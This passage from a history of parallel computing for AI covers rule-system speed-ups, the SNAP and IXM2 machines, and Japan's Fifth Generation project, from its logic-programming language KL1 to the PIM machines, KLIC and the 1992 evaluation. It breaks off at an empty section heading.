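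The Encore results also show why extra processors would not have helped much. Gupta's group counted how many small tasks were ready to run at each moment. In a short cycle of Weaver, with about 100 tasks, an average of 6.5 were ready, so the speed-up could hardly pass 6.5 with any number of processors. In a longer cycle, with about 300 tasks, the number peaked at 66, but only a few were ready during the last quarter of the cycle because each task produced the input for the next. Even if more processors had cut the first three-quarters to nothing, the cycle would have run only four times faster than it already did.

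Tourney did worst because two of its rules had conditions with no variable in common. The program had to combine every fact that satisfied one condition with every fact that satisfied the other, so 50 facts of each kind made 2,500 pairs. The software stored partial matches in a table according to the value of the shared variable, so that processes could work in different parts of it. With no shared variable, all the pairs went to the same place and the processes queued for it. When the researchers used their knowledge of tournaments to rewrite the two rules, the speed-up rose from 2.7 to 5.1 on the same hardware.

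### Stolfo's objection

In a 1984 report, Gupta concluded that DADO would need more than 200,000 processors to run R1 by the original method and would hardly beat a good serial program. Stolfo (1984) replied within months in *A Note on Implementing OPS5 Production Systems on DADO*, partly on technical grounds. Gupta had given every rule its own processor and a hundred more for its facts. But if only 30 or so rules need work at a time, Stolfo wrote, each processor can hold about 60 rules, chosen so that a cycle seldom affects two in the same group. This layout uses 32 rule processors, each with 30 processors of facts below it. Another 31 processors join the branches, which brings the total to 1,023, the size of DADO2.

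This is a good answer on cost, though Stolfo called the even division of rules a conjecture. He was also conceding most of Gupta's point. The machine designed for 100,000 processors could do without 99,000 of them on R1 because the program had no work for them. Stolfo also admitted that his speeds were projections, and that with the Lisp software then available he would be "delighted" with ten cycles a second.

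His other objection was that OPS5 programs have little parallelism because people wrote them for serial computers, and that the problems they solve may have much more. R1, for example, configured the processor, then the memory, then the peripherals and then the cables, and its rules forced it to finish each stage before starting the next. But a customer's order may show from the outset that the machine needs a particular kind of memory. The processor stage could pass that on at once, so the memory stage could begin while the processor stage was still running. In two small experiments at Columbia, programs written in OPS5 with a few parallel constructs added needed only a sixth to a tenth as many cycles.

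Reducing the number of cycles does not reduce running time proportionately, since each cycle does more work, and two small programs are weak evidence about R1. Still, Tourney supports Stolfo's argument, because rewriting two of its rules nearly doubled its speed-up. Other rule programs also suited parallel hardware better than OPS5 programs did. Boulanger (1986), in *Parallelism in the Execution of a Routine Knowledge Rule System*, got substantial speed-up from a different type of rule system on the Butterfly parallel computer.

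Gupta and Stolfo disagreed less than their papers suggest. Gupta wrote in his summary that the number of affected rules depends mainly on the program's author and the nature of the problem, and Stolfo wanted authors to write different programs. Both views imply that parallelism comes from the program and that adding processors does not create it. This was a problem for the speed claim, because AI laboratories wanted a machine that would run the programs they already had. Someone who had spent years extracting rules from experts would have had to reorganize those rules before the hardware could help.

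### SNAP and IXM2

Semantic networks looked more promising because marker passing lets one instruction act on thousands of links. Around 1990, two groups built marker-passing machines with far fewer processors than the Connection Machine.

Dan Moldovan's group at the University of Southern California built SNAP, the Semantic Network Array Processor, chiefly for understanding natural language. The SNAP-1 prototype had 32 clusters containing a total of 144 mass-produced signal-processing chips, which were designed for fast arithmetic. Each cluster held part of the semantic network and passed markers to the others.

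Tetsuya Higuchi and colleagues built IXM2 at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory. It had only 64 processors for working on the network, but its designers claimed 256K-fold parallelism by counting the words in its associative memory. An associative memory compares a pattern with every word at once and marks the words that match, whereas an ordinary memory returns the word at a given address. Each processor had 4,096 words of associative memory, for a total of 262,144, or 256K.

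If each word of IXM2's memory stands for a concept and has one bit for "red" and another for "fruit", the processors can find red fruit by searching for words with both bits on and setting a third bit in all of them. This takes a couple of memory operations, however many concepts there are. The memory can also pass markers. If every word records the concept directly above it, a single search for "apple" finds all the kinds of apple, and the machine can mark them together. DADO used the processors below each rule in the same way, but it needed a whole microprocessor for each group of facts, where IXM2 used one word of memory.

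The 256K figure is the number of comparisons the machine can make at once, and all of them are the same comparison. The 64 processors have to do any arithmetic, follow unusual links and send messages to other parts of the network, so the parallelism for that work is at most 64.

Hiroaki Kitano and Higuchi used IXM2 to translate sentences by searching stored examples for the ones closest to each new sentence. The task suited the hardware because, as in the census program, every stored example needs the same comparison. Some other searches of a network leave the memory almost idle. A search for all living things may mark tens of thousands of concepts in a few steps, but a search upwards from Clyde the elephant marks one concept at a time, so only one of the memory's 262,144 words matches at each step.

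## Japan's Fifth Generation project: the plan and the machines

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project ran from 1982 to 1993 and ended with a family of parallel computers, the largest of which had up to 512 processors. Five of its ten planners came from the Electrotechnical Laboratory, where Higuchi's group later built IXM2, a much smaller project. Hillis had started with a way of searching networks, and DADO's designers with an existing kind of rule program. The Japanese planners started with a type of programming language and designed their machines to run it. They expected the language to suit both people writing down knowledge and engineers building parallel hardware.

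### What the planners wanted

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body, to study what computers the 1990s would need. JIPDEC set up a committee in 1979 under Tohru Moto-oka, an electrical engineer at the University of Tokyo. About a hundred people held well over a hundred meetings, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), which draws on a history by Koichi Furukawa, one of the planners. Engineers divided existing computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to very-large-scale integrated circuits. All four had used the von Neumann architecture, and the fifth was to abandon it.

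In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the committee wrote that Japan no longer needed to chase more advanced countries and should set its own goals. It hoped that computers able to reason with stored knowledge would raise productivity in offices and on farms, save energy and help an ageing society. The committee was also worried about software, which by then cost more to develop than hardware. Its targets for about 1990 were specific:

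| System | Target |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | 100,000 words, 90% accurate, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation |
| Question answering | at least 5,000 words and 10,000 inference rules |
| Typewriter for speech | 10,000 words, correcting the speaker's errors |
| Picture understanding | about 100,000 stored items |
| Knowledge retrieval | an answer within several seconds, from a database of up to 1,000 gigabytes |

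The committee measured reasoning speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). One inference is a step such as "a tyre is part of a wheel, and a wheel is part of a bicycle, so a tyre is part of a bicycle". JIPDEC estimated that an ordinary computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for each step, and that machines of the time reached 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The target was a maximum speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, at least 1,000 times faster. The committee proposed a prototype with about a thousand processors. To reach even the lower target, each processor would have to match the fastest machines of 1981 without losing any time waiting for the others.

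JIPDEC presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and it alarmed several Western governments. In April 1982 MITI and a group of companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. Alain Michard, who reviewed the project's June 1992 conference, wrote that ICOT had grown from about 40 researchers to about 200, including some foreign visitors.

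MITI divided the work into three stages. The first, in fiscal years 1982 to 1984, was for basic technology and cost about ¥8 billion. The second, which ran to 1988, was for small and medium-sized subsystems and cost about ¥22 billion. The last, which MITI extended from three years to four, was for the complete prototype and cost nearly ¥25 billion.

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the project's total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million at 130 yen to the dollar. Popular accounts often say a billion dollars, but the total would reach that only at about 54 yen to the dollar.

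The project narrowed early. In a *New York Times* article summarized in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, 1984), Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's research director, spoke of drastic cuts to the work on vision, speech and translation. Three years later, he told a conference of translation researchers that the project did not directly include machine translation (Fuchi, 1987, *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*). Machine translation, the first target in the table, had become a possible use for the technology, while the inference machine and its language remained targets.

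### Logic programming as a bridge

Fuchi and Furukawa described logic programming as the "bridge" between knowledge processing and parallel computer architecture, but they called this a conjecture. Nobody had shown that one language could serve both purposes, and the 1981 plan had listed several other kinds of machine to investigate, including an improved von Neumann computer.

Here is a logic program with three lines:

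    ready(bicycle) if available(frame) and available(wheel)
    available(X) if in-stock(X)
    available(X) if on-order(X)

The first line means that a bicycle is ready to build if a frame and a wheel are available. The other two mean that anything is available if it is in stock or on order. The capital X is a variable that can stand for any item. To run the program, someone asks whether a bicycle is ready to build. The computer uses the first line to split that question into two, about the frame and the wheel. It then uses the other lines to answer each one by searching the stock list or the order book. The programmer states the rules, and the computer works out the steps.

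The planners saw that one notation could do several jobs in software. A plain statement such as in-stock(frame) is an entry in a database, and the three lines above resemble the rules of an expert system. *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 1982) points out that the notation also suits grammar, as in the rule that one phrase followed by another is a sentence if the first is a noun phrase and the second a verb phrase. Robert Kowalski, of Imperial College London, had helped to found logic programming, but the extent of the project's commitment to it surprised him.

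Logic programming was attractive for parallel hardware because it leaves the order of most steps open. In a conventional program, the instruction "add 4 to the total" changes the total, so its position among the other instructions matters. A logic program never changes a variable once it has a value, so any processor can use the value as soon as it exists. Computer architects had already invented languages with this single-assignment rule to get around the von Neumann bottleneck. Kowalski regarded those languages as special cases of logic programming, which he saw as the "missing link" between them and the rule-based languages of AI.

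Because the planners fixed the language first, they could turn common operations into machine instructions and leave rare ones in software. Fuchi wrote that the project was trying to change the boundary between hardware and software.

The plan combined the speed claim with a version of the architecture claim. *The direction the FGCS Project will take* (Fuchi, 1983) says that AI research needs radically more powerful computers and that logic is the key to parallel architecture. Fahlman had given each concept its own hardware, so the structure of his machine was the structure of the knowledge. ICOT's hardware had to suit the steps of logical deduction, whatever the subject. If intelligence did not depend much on deduction, the machine would have no special advantage.

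### Two kinds of parallelism

The bicycle program can use several processors in two ways. In and-parallelism, one processor can look for a frame while another looks for a wheel, because the first line needs both. In or-parallelism, one processor can check the stock list for a frame while another checks the order book, because either will do. Together they allow four searches at once. A product with 100 parts, each available in ten ways, would allow 1,000.

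And-parallelism is easy when the conditions are independent, as they are for the frame and the wheel. Conditions that share a variable cause the same problem as in DADO's rules. If the program has to find something that Mary wants and Bob supplies, one processor may choose a bicycle, which Mary wants, while another chooses a wheel, which Bob supplies. The processors must either agree on each shared value or compare all their results afterwards.

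Or-parallelism avoids this conflict because the alternatives are separate attempts, and Kowalski thought it was the easier kind to build. Moto-oka and a colleague had already tested a small or-parallel machine with 24 cheap microprocessors, eight of them for communication. But each alternative has its own value for X, so each needs its own record of the answers so far. Three choices at each of ten steps make 59,049 alternatives. A machine with a thousand processors would soon have more alternatives than processors, and would spend time and memory keeping their records separate.

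Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, uses neither kind. It takes conditions from left to right and rules from top to bottom. When a rule fails, Prolog backtracks, returning to the last choice and trying the next one. The order of the lines therefore matters. In Kowalski's example about the parts of a bicycle, the rules are logically correct, but Prolog prints two of the three parts and then runs forever without reaching the third.

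ICOT adopted Prolog at the start and used it for its early software. But the project needed a language for writing every part of a parallel system, including the operating system, and Prolog had no way to describe activities that run at the same time and exchange information. Backtracking, in which a program undoes a failed choice and tries another rule, also suits an operating system badly, because the system can't undo actions such as printing a page.

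Ueda (1989), in *Parallelism in Logic Programming*, compared two approaches to parallelism. The system could find the parallelism in ordinary logic programs automatically, or programmers could describe parallel processes in a new kind of logic language. ICOT chose the second option after what Ueda (1999), in *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming*, recalled as a "big controversy" inside the institute in 1983 and 1984. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory had already designed one such language and Ehud Shapiro another, and in 1985 Kazunori Ueda published a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). A Horn clause is a statement of the form "A if B and C".

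### How guarded clauses work

A clause in GHC has a head, a guard and a body. The head shows which cases the clause can handle, the guard may add further tests, and the body contains the work. A program runs as a collection of small processes, and each process looks for a clause that fits its case. Three rules control what it may do:

1. While it tests the head and the guard, the process may read the values it was given but may not fill in an empty variable.
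2. If a test depends on a variable that is still empty, the process waits.
3. When the tests of one clause succeed, the process commits to that clause and discards the others permanently. If several succeed, the system picks any one of them.

The first two rules deal with the problem of Mary and Bob, because the clauses determine which process sets a variable and which processes wait to read it. The third deals with the growth of alternatives, because the program follows only one line of computation and keeps one record of the answers.

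ICOT found the full GHC language too general, because a guard could contain a whole program. Flat GHC, a 1986 version, allowed only simple built-in tests in the guard, such as whether one number is larger than another. In 1987 and 1988 ICOT turned Flat GHC into KL1, its "kernel language", mainly by adding ways to control groups of processes and decide where they run.

A KL1 program for joining two lists has two clauses:

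    append([], Y, Z)    :- true | Z = Y.
    append([A|X], Y, Z) :- true | Z = [A|W], append(X, Y, W).

The head is on the far left, followed by the guard, where "true" adds no tests. The vertical bar after "true" marks the commitment, and the body follows it. The notation [] means an empty list, and [A|X] means a list whose first item is A and whose remaining items are X. Under the first clause, joining an empty list to Y gives Y. Under the second, the joined list starts with A and continues with W, the result of joining X to Y.

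Suppose a process has to join [1, 2] to [3] and put the result in Z.

1. The first list is not empty, so only the second clause fits. The process sets Z to a list that starts with 1 and continues with W, which is still empty. A new process starts joining [2] to [3].
2. The second clause fits again. W becomes a list that starts with 2 and continues with another empty variable, V. A third process starts joining [] to [3].
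3. Now the first clause fits, and V becomes [3]. Z is therefore [1, 2, 3].

Each of these replacements is a reduction. ICOT gave the speed of its parallel machines in reductions per second (RPS), usually measured on this program.

Now suppose that the first list does not exist yet. One process reads numbers from a disk into a list P, a second appends [3] to P to produce Z, and a third adds up the numbers in Z. At first P has no value, so the append process cannot tell which clause fits. It waits for P, and the adding process waits for Z.

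When the disk supplies a 1, the reading process sets P to a list that starts with 1 and continues with an empty variable. The second clause now fits, so the append process passes the 1 on to Z and waits for the rest of P. The adding process can add the 1 before the rest arrives, so with a list of a million numbers, all three processes can work at once on different parts of the list.

The programmer writes no instructions for sending messages or synchronizing the processes, because an empty variable does both. Processes also wait only for the data they need. The append process never reads the contents of its second list, so it can finish while another process is still filling that list in. Shapiro (1989), in *The Family of Concurrent Logic Programming Languages*, showed how programmers could use the same device to build much more elaborate networks of processes, including ones that change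 shape as they run.

### What the project gave up

In Prolog the append program also works backwards. Given the result [1, 2], Prolog finds all three pairs of lists that could make it: an empty list and [1, 2], [1] and [2], and [1, 2] and an empty list. The same query in KL1 gets no answer, because the append process waits for a first list that never arrives. A KL1 programmer who wants to split lists has to write another program.

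Commitment can also lose an answer. Shapiro used a small Prolog program that looks for an item that appears on both of two lists, say [a, b] and [b, c]. Prolog tries a, finds that it is not on the second list, then goes back and tries b, which is. If a programmer directly turns each line into a guarded clause, the process may commit to a and fail without trying b, although b follows from the program. Logicians call a method complete if it finds every answer that follows. Prolog is not fully complete, as the endless bicycle search shows, but KL1 omits the search that completeness depends on.

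Ueda wrote that many people saw the new languages as logic programming minus completeness, a view he considered superficial. A program needs commitment when it deals with the outside world. A receptionist, for example, serves whoever seems to have arrived first rather than trying every possible order to find the best one. Most programs never have to choose at all. Only one clause of append fits any given list, so commitment loses no solutions when the program runs forwards.

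The programmer can also write the search explicitly. For the two lists, one process can go through the first list and start a new process to check each item, while another collects the items that pass. This finds every answer and runs the checks in parallel. In 1986 Ueda published a method for translating Prolog programs into GHC programs that search exhaustively, and ICOT later wrote a theorem prover in KL1. But Ueda called combining search with prompt reaction to outside events one of the hardest problems in the field.

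These are good answers for a systems programmer, but they weaken the case for logic programming as a link between knowledge and parallel hardware. The 1981 plan had described logic languages as suited to "trial-and-error logical inferences", but KL1 left programmers to write the trial and error themselves. According to Ueda, most branches of logic programming belong with AI in some way, while the branch that produced KL1 is chiefly about concurrency, the study of activities that overlap in time. KL1 was directly connected to parallel hardware, but writing down knowledge took another layer of software. ICOT built further languages on top of KL1 for this purpose, and its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes two of them, Quixote and a language for problems stated as constraints.

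Fuchi and Furukawa announced in 1987 that the first four years had substantially confirmed their conjecture. That same year, the flat version of GHC first ran on a parallel machine, which had six processors.

### The PSI and the Multi-PSI

ICOT's researchers needed somewhere to write logic programs before any parallel machine existed, so they began with a single-processor workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI). It ran ESP, an extended Prolog, and ICOT wrote its operating system, SIMPOS, in the same language. Few operating systems had been written in a logic language, so SIMPOS was also a test of logic programming for system software. ICOT also built Delta, a machine for searching tables of facts, as a first step towards the planned knowledge base.

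The processor of the first PSI filled more than ten circuit boards. The second model's needed three, and each processor of the later parallel machines fitted on one. An 80-megabyte memory shrank from 16 boards to four and then to one. Most of the reduction came from general progress in chips. Kahaner reported Furukawa's estimate that chip capacity was quadrupling every three years.

ICOT built its first parallel machine, the Multi-PSI, by connecting the processors of several PSI workstations, and had to design only the network controller from scratch. The first version, in 1987, had six processors and the second, in 1988, had 64. The Multi-PSI was useful mainly because it let programmers work on KL1, its operating system and its applications for about four years before the final machines were ready.

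### The five Parallel Inference Machines

In the final stage, ICOT developed five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM). All were MIMD machines that ran KL1, but they differed in how their processors shared memory and exchanged data. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives each model's maximum size and memory per cluster, and the totals can be calculated from these figures.

| Model | Processors | Arrangement | Total memory |
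|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of 8, joined as a hypercube | 16 gigabytes |
| PIM/m | 256 | single processors in a flat grid | 20 gigabytes |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of 8, joined by a central switch | 5 gigabytes |
| PIM/k | 16 | one cluster with two levels of cache | 1 gigabyte |
| PIM/i | 16 | two clusters of 8 | 640 megabytes |

The last two were experiments in how to organize a single cluster. At full size, the five models have 1,056 processors between them, which agrees with ICOT's figure of about 1,000 in total for its inference machine. The committee had proposed one prototype with a thousand processors, but the largest machine could have only about half that many.

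PIM/p and PIM/m are the two main designs. In PIM/p, the eight processors of a cluster share one memory. If the append process and the adding process run in the same cluster, one writes the next item into the shared memory and the other reads it there. If they run in different clusters, the item crosses a network like the Connection Machine's, but with six dimensions instead of twelve, so it passes through at most six connections.

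In PIM/m, every processor has its own memory, and all communication goes through the grid. If the 256 processors form a 16-by-16 square, a message between opposite corners takes 30 steps. ICOT kept the design close to the Multi-PSI so that existing programs would run on it. Using the grid for all communication also made PIM/m simpler to build and extend. PIM/p was faster for groups of processes that communicate constantly, provided that the software kept them in the same cluster.

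### Hardware for running KL1

Special hardware for KL1 was mostly meant to speed up the tests that processes make before they commit. Almost every step in KL1 begins with one. For example, when an append process looks at its first list, it may find an empty list, a non-empty list, an empty variable, or a pointer to a value stored elsewhere in memory.

The PIM processors used a tagged memory, in which every word carries a few extra bits that record the type of data it holds. A tagged processor can use these bits to go straight to the right instructions, whereas a conventional processor has to fetch the word, extract the type bits and compare them with each possible type in turn. Lisp machines had used the same idea to check that values were numbers while adding them.

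When a program sets one empty variable equal to another, the first becomes a pointer to the second. After many such steps, a process may have to follow a chain of pointers to find a value. A dedicated instruction, dereference, follows the chain to its end.

A language that never changes a value also uses up memory quickly. Appending to a list of a million items creates a million new list cells and usually leaves the million old ones unused. Sooner or later the machine has to stop and look for cells to reuse. In 1987 ICOT's researchers published a scheme that reduces this work by using one extra bit to record whether more than one pointer to a piece of data may exist. If there is only one, the process that reads the data is its last user, and the machine can reuse the memory immediately. The append process can then write each new cell over the old one it has just read.

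Processors that share a memory usually keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories of their own, called caches. When the append process fills in a variable, another processor may still have a copy that shows it as empty. In PIM/p, each cache monitors the connection to the shared memory and discards its copy when another processor writes to the same place. In PIM/i, the new value is sent to every cache that holds a copy. Discarding copies is efficient when the data are mostly for one processor's own use, while sending the new value is efficient when another processor is waiting for it, as is common in KL1. The project built five models partly to compare such choices.

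Building the five models was an expensive way to compare them, because ICOT was designing several kinds of processor for machines that would use about a thousand in all. The processors followed three approaches to instruction design, and all five models used specially designed chips. Their clocks ran at 10 to 20 million cycles a second. By 1991, Thinking Machines had concluded that it should buy its processors from a company that sold them in large numbers.

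### PIMOS and the placing of work

ICOT wrote the operating system for these machines, PIMOS, entirely in KL1. A KL1 program is a long chain of conditions joined by "and", which fails if any one condition fails. If the operating system and the users' programs formed one chain, an error in a single user's program would crash the whole machine.

KL1 has a construct called a *shoen*, the Japanese word for a manor. PIMOS runs a program inside a *shoen* so that it can monitor and stop the program from outside, and a failure inside the *shoen* does not spread. A single central manager for several hundred processors would have become a serial bottleneck of the kind Amdahl described, so PIMOS divides the management among a hierarchy of processes.

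The programmer still has to decide where work runs. In KL1, adding "@node(3)" to a process sends it to processor 3, and another annotation can raise or lower its priority. According to *Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's description of its machines, these annotations don't affect the program's meaning, so a programmer can move processes to balance the load without making the answers wrong.

Programmers could easily specify in KL1 which steps could run in parallel, but choosing which ones to send to another processor was much harder. One step of append takes a few millionths of a second, and sending it to another processor may take much longer than doing it locally. A program that sent every step elsewhere would run more slowly than on one processor, so programmers had to group steps into pieces large enough to be worth sending but small enough to keep all the processors busy. ICOT's *OS for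 Parallel Inference Machines* lists tools that help with this, including a display of how busy each processor is and libraries that distribute work semi-automatically.

To run the same programs on five different machines, ICOT compiled KL1 into an intermediate language, KL1-B, and wrote a separate translation from KL1-B for each processor. KL1-B could also be translated into C, the usual language for systems programming, and run on a computer without tags, special caches or a dereference instruction, which mattered more than the differences between the models.

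ICOT had used this mainly to simulate and debug its software, but by the end of the project it had become the way to let outsiders run that software. ICOT had released its KL1 software to the public, but the larger programs ran only on PSI and PIM machines, which hardly anyone outside the project owned. Kahaner reported that a follow-on project, for fiscal years 1993 and 1994, would move KL1 and PIMOS to ordinary Unix computers and avoid machine-specific features.

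## Japan's Fifth Generation project: what was measured and how it was judged

ICOT demonstrated its parallel machines at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992, which drew almost 2,000 people. Foreign researchers evaluated the project at a workshop that week. They had a headline speed, about twenty demonstration programs and a large body of software to judge, but very few comparisons with other computers.

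### How fast the machines were

*What is PIM?*, ICOT's short description of its machines, gives one PIM/p or PIM/m processor a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second (RPS) on the append program, and a full 512-processor PIM/p about 250 million RPS. That is about 488,000 RPS per processor, within the range for a single processor, so the total is the speed of one processor multiplied by 512. PIM/m had a peak of 128 million logical inferences per second (LIPS) with 256 processors, or 500,000 per processor.

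The 1981 plan set a target of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS from about a thousand processors. On these figures, PIM/p reached two and a half times the minimum target with half the processors, and PIM/m slightly exceeded that minimum.

Other figures from inside the project do not agree. Ueda (2018), in *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages"), a lecture to Japanese software researchers, gave PIM/m 200 million LIPS, or 780,000 per processor. A forecast by Furukawa, which Kahaner published in 1993, implies a much lower speed. Furukawa expected a single circuit board to reach 20 million LIPS by about 2000, and called this 100 times faster than PIM. A PIM board held one processor, so this implies about 200,000 LIPS per processor and 102 million for a full PIM/p. Furukawa also estimated that a PIM processor was about two and a half times as fast as one in the Multi-PSI. Ueda gave the Multi-PSI 5 million LIPS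 from 64 processors, or 78,000 each, which again implies about 200,000 for a PIM processor. Depending on which figures are used, the largest machine either beat the lower target comfortably or only just met it.

All the figures depend on what counts as an inference. In 1981 JIPDEC assumed that each one would take an ordinary computer 100 to 1,000 instructions. *What is PIM?* equates 250 million reductions with about 3.6 billion instructions a second, or 14 instructions per reduction. At JIPDEC's lower figure of 100 instructions, the same machine would have run at 36 million LIPS, about a third of the lower target. Sten-Åke Tärnlund, one of the evaluators, thought PIM had exceeded the target, but added that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS" (Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*).

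Append overstates a machine's speed for several reasons. Its steps are short and nearly identical, only one clause matches at each step, and the list is already in memory when the test starts. A processor running it also never waits for another process or sends a message, so multiplying its speed by 512 gives the speed of 512 processors that don't communicate.

A count of inferences also measures the steps a program takes, not the results it produces. Naive reverse, a common test for logic programming systems, reverses a list by reversing everything after the first item and then appending that item to the end. This takes 496 steps for a list of 30 items, 465 of them append steps. A better program, which builds up the reversed list as it goes, needs about 31. A machine that does 500,000 LIPS takes about a millisecond to run naive reverse, while a machine a quarter as fast can run the better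 program in about a quarter of a millisecond.

Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) compared implementations of KL1 in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, using naive reverse and then a program called life, presumably the well-known simulation of cells on a grid. They reported that life showed "quite a different aspect" from append. In a simulation of that kind, each cell's next state depends on the states of its neighbours, so the processes spend much of their time exchanging data. Kahaner, who attended the 1992 conference for the US Office of Naval Research, wrote that it remained to be seen whether the machines could reach or sustain 100 million LIPS in a real application.

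### What the programs did

ICOT reported that its application programs ran "several dozens to hundreds of times" faster on the parallel machines than on a single processor. This was much more than the roughly tenfold gain that Gupta's group expected for production systems. Kahaner also saw good speed-ups at the demonstrations, in a few cases close to the number of processors.

Several of the programs helped design chips. One placed circuit cells on the chip, another routed the wires between them, and a third simulated the finished circuit. Others compared protein sequences and looked for shared patterns, diagnosed faults in an industrial plant, or analysed the structure of a text. A legal reasoning program used ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, to draw conclusions.

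MGTP (the Model Generation Theorem Prover) shows why some of these programs gained so much. It works forwards from facts and rules, and splits the problem into cases whenever a rule allows more than one conclusion. For example, suppose that Ann or Bob took a key, and that whoever took it has a pass. To prove that Ann or Bob has a pass, the program assumes that neither does. If Ann took the key, she has a pass, which contradicts the assumption. The same happens if Bob took it, so the assumption is false. Each case has its own facts, so different processors can work on the cases independently. If every case splits in two, twenty times in a row, the result is about a million cases, enough to keep any of ICOT's machines busy.

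These speed-ups compare many PIM processors with one. A program that ran 100 times faster on 256 processors would be using about 40% of their capacity, a respectable result for irregular work. But by ICOT's own conversion, each processor ran only about 7 million instructions a second. Someone choosing a computer would want to compare the whole machine with the best workstation. If the workstation ran the program ten times faster than one PIM processor, the whole machine would be only ten times faster than the workstation.

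The programs also had no outside users. Kahaner called them interesting small prototypes and thought ICOT might have done better to let a few big applications drive the project. Fuchi told the conference that some were nearly large enough for practical use, but that their purpose was to demonstrate parallel inference. Ehud Shapiro, whose own language had influenced KL1, had hoped that ten years would prove the superiority of logic programming beyond doubt. Shapiro (1992) concluded that the applications had shown the approach to be practical but not superior. He blamed the short time left for writing them and, more importantly, their artificial setting, since programs are best developed by the people who need them.

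### KLIC and the value of special hardware

The follow-on project of 1993 and 1994, which cost ¥2.8 billion, was meant to let other people use ICOT's software, but almost by accident it also became ICOT's best test of its special hardware. Chikayama (1994), in *Parallel Basic Software*, listed what had stopped other people from using the software. ICOT had built the PIMs as experiments, with little thought for cost. The PIMs ran only one high-level language, KL1, so nobody could reuse existing programs, and their operating system was unfamiliar to new users.

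Chikayama's group therefore wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 into ordinary C that a standard compiler can turn into instructions for whatever computer the user has. The group put portability first and gave up ideas that needed hardware support.

KLIC still had to record the type of each piece of data, which the PIM processors did with extra bits in every word. It used a method that works on ordinary chips. If every item in memory starts at a multiple of four, the last two binary digits of its address are always zero, so a program can store a type there instead. A pointer to a list cell at address 1000 might be stored as 1001, with the final 1 meaning "list cell". To read the cell, the program subtracts one from the stored value, which a normal load instruction can do itself, so removing the type takes no extra instruction.

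The researchers then moved the part of KLIC that runs on a single processor to PIM/p. They could now run the same programs on the same machine in two ways, with the original KL1 system, which used the special features, and with compiled C, which used only simple general-purpose instructions. On average the two were about equally fast. Chikayama had not expected this and suggested three reasons:

- The original system was ready for several processors to share its memory, and paid for this even when only one was working. KLIC's single-processor version was not.
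- The original system's scheme for reusing memory immediately needed a list of free cells, and maintaining the list cost much more than simply taking the next unused cell and cleaning up occasionally.
- The original system used 64 bits for each pointer and KLIC used 32. A list cell holds two pointers, so a 64-kilobyte cache has room for about 4,000 of the original's cells or 8,000 of KLIC's.

Only the first reason makes the comparison unfair to the special hardware. The others are drawbacks of the design itself. Chikayama found that the processors handled the extra bit for memory reuse efficiently, but reusing memory in this way brought little benefit. The bit was more useful for letting a program change one element of a large array in place without copying the rest.

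KLIC was much slower than the special hardware at suspending a process that had to wait for data. This could have been a serious weakness, because waiting on an empty variable was the central idea of KL1, but only a few applications suspended processes often.

The result shows that the special features together gave no average advantage on one processor, but not that each feature was useless. Tags and the dereference instruction may have saved time that the memory scheme and the long pointers lost. To find out, ICOT would have had to run one KL1 system with and without each feature. The original system was also hard to beat, as ICOT had more than doubled its speed on PIM/p over the two years of the follow-on project.

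Chikayama judged the original system more favorably. On Unix machines, KLIC ran standard test programs about twice as fast as SICStus Prolog, a widely used system that generated machine code directly, and Chikayama reasoned that the original system must have been reasonably efficient to keep up with KLIC. But he also found that the lack of backtracking in KL1 helped KLIC considerably, so part of its lead over Prolog came from leaving out the search that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

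Special hardware probably mattered more for communication. KL1 on the PIMs used the network directly, while KLIC sent its messages through Unix and a general message-passing package called PVM. Kumon and Hatazawa found that KLIC's speed on several machines depended entirely on PVM. Even on the PIMs, messages between clusters took so long that programmers had to keep related data close together. Chikayama reported that they could usually do this without losing much parallelism, and a program that sends few messages gains little from a fast network.

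KLIC also remained in use after the machines did not. Ueda's laboratory maintained it until the early 2000s and revived it in 2016 for ordinary multi-core processors. Ueda reported that one modern core ran it ten times faster than ten cores had twenty years earlier. If those ten cores had shared the work perfectly, a single core had become about a hundred times faster, and the programs gained this speedup without special hardware.

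### Who judged the project in 1992

Most of the evaluators at the 1992 workshop worked on logic programming, and several had close ties to ICOT. Shapiro described the event as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which members of the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for more funding. Shapiro, who was one of them, conceded that such uniform opinions might still be sensible.

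Wolfgang Bibel, a German researcher on automated reasoning, had known Fuchi since 1979 and admitted that his judgment might be biased as a result (Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*). Evan Tick of the University of Oregon had worked at ICOT for a year. Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström came from the Swedish Institute of Computer Science and wrote that ICOT had influenced the institute's founding (Haridi and Sundstrom, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*). These ties are a reason to give their praise less weight and their criticisms more.

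According to Shapiro, nearly all the speakers praised the language GHC and the operating system PIMOS. Most thought the hardware would matter less in the long run, and some called the heavy investment in it a mistake. The speakers also agreed that ICOT had limited its influence by releasing software that ran only on its own machines.

Ross Overbeek, an American researcher on automated reasoning and parallel programming, called PIMOS and the five PIMs a major achievement. He thought it "likely (but far from certain)" that ICOT's ideas would become central to parallel programming (*A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*).

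### Was it a failure?

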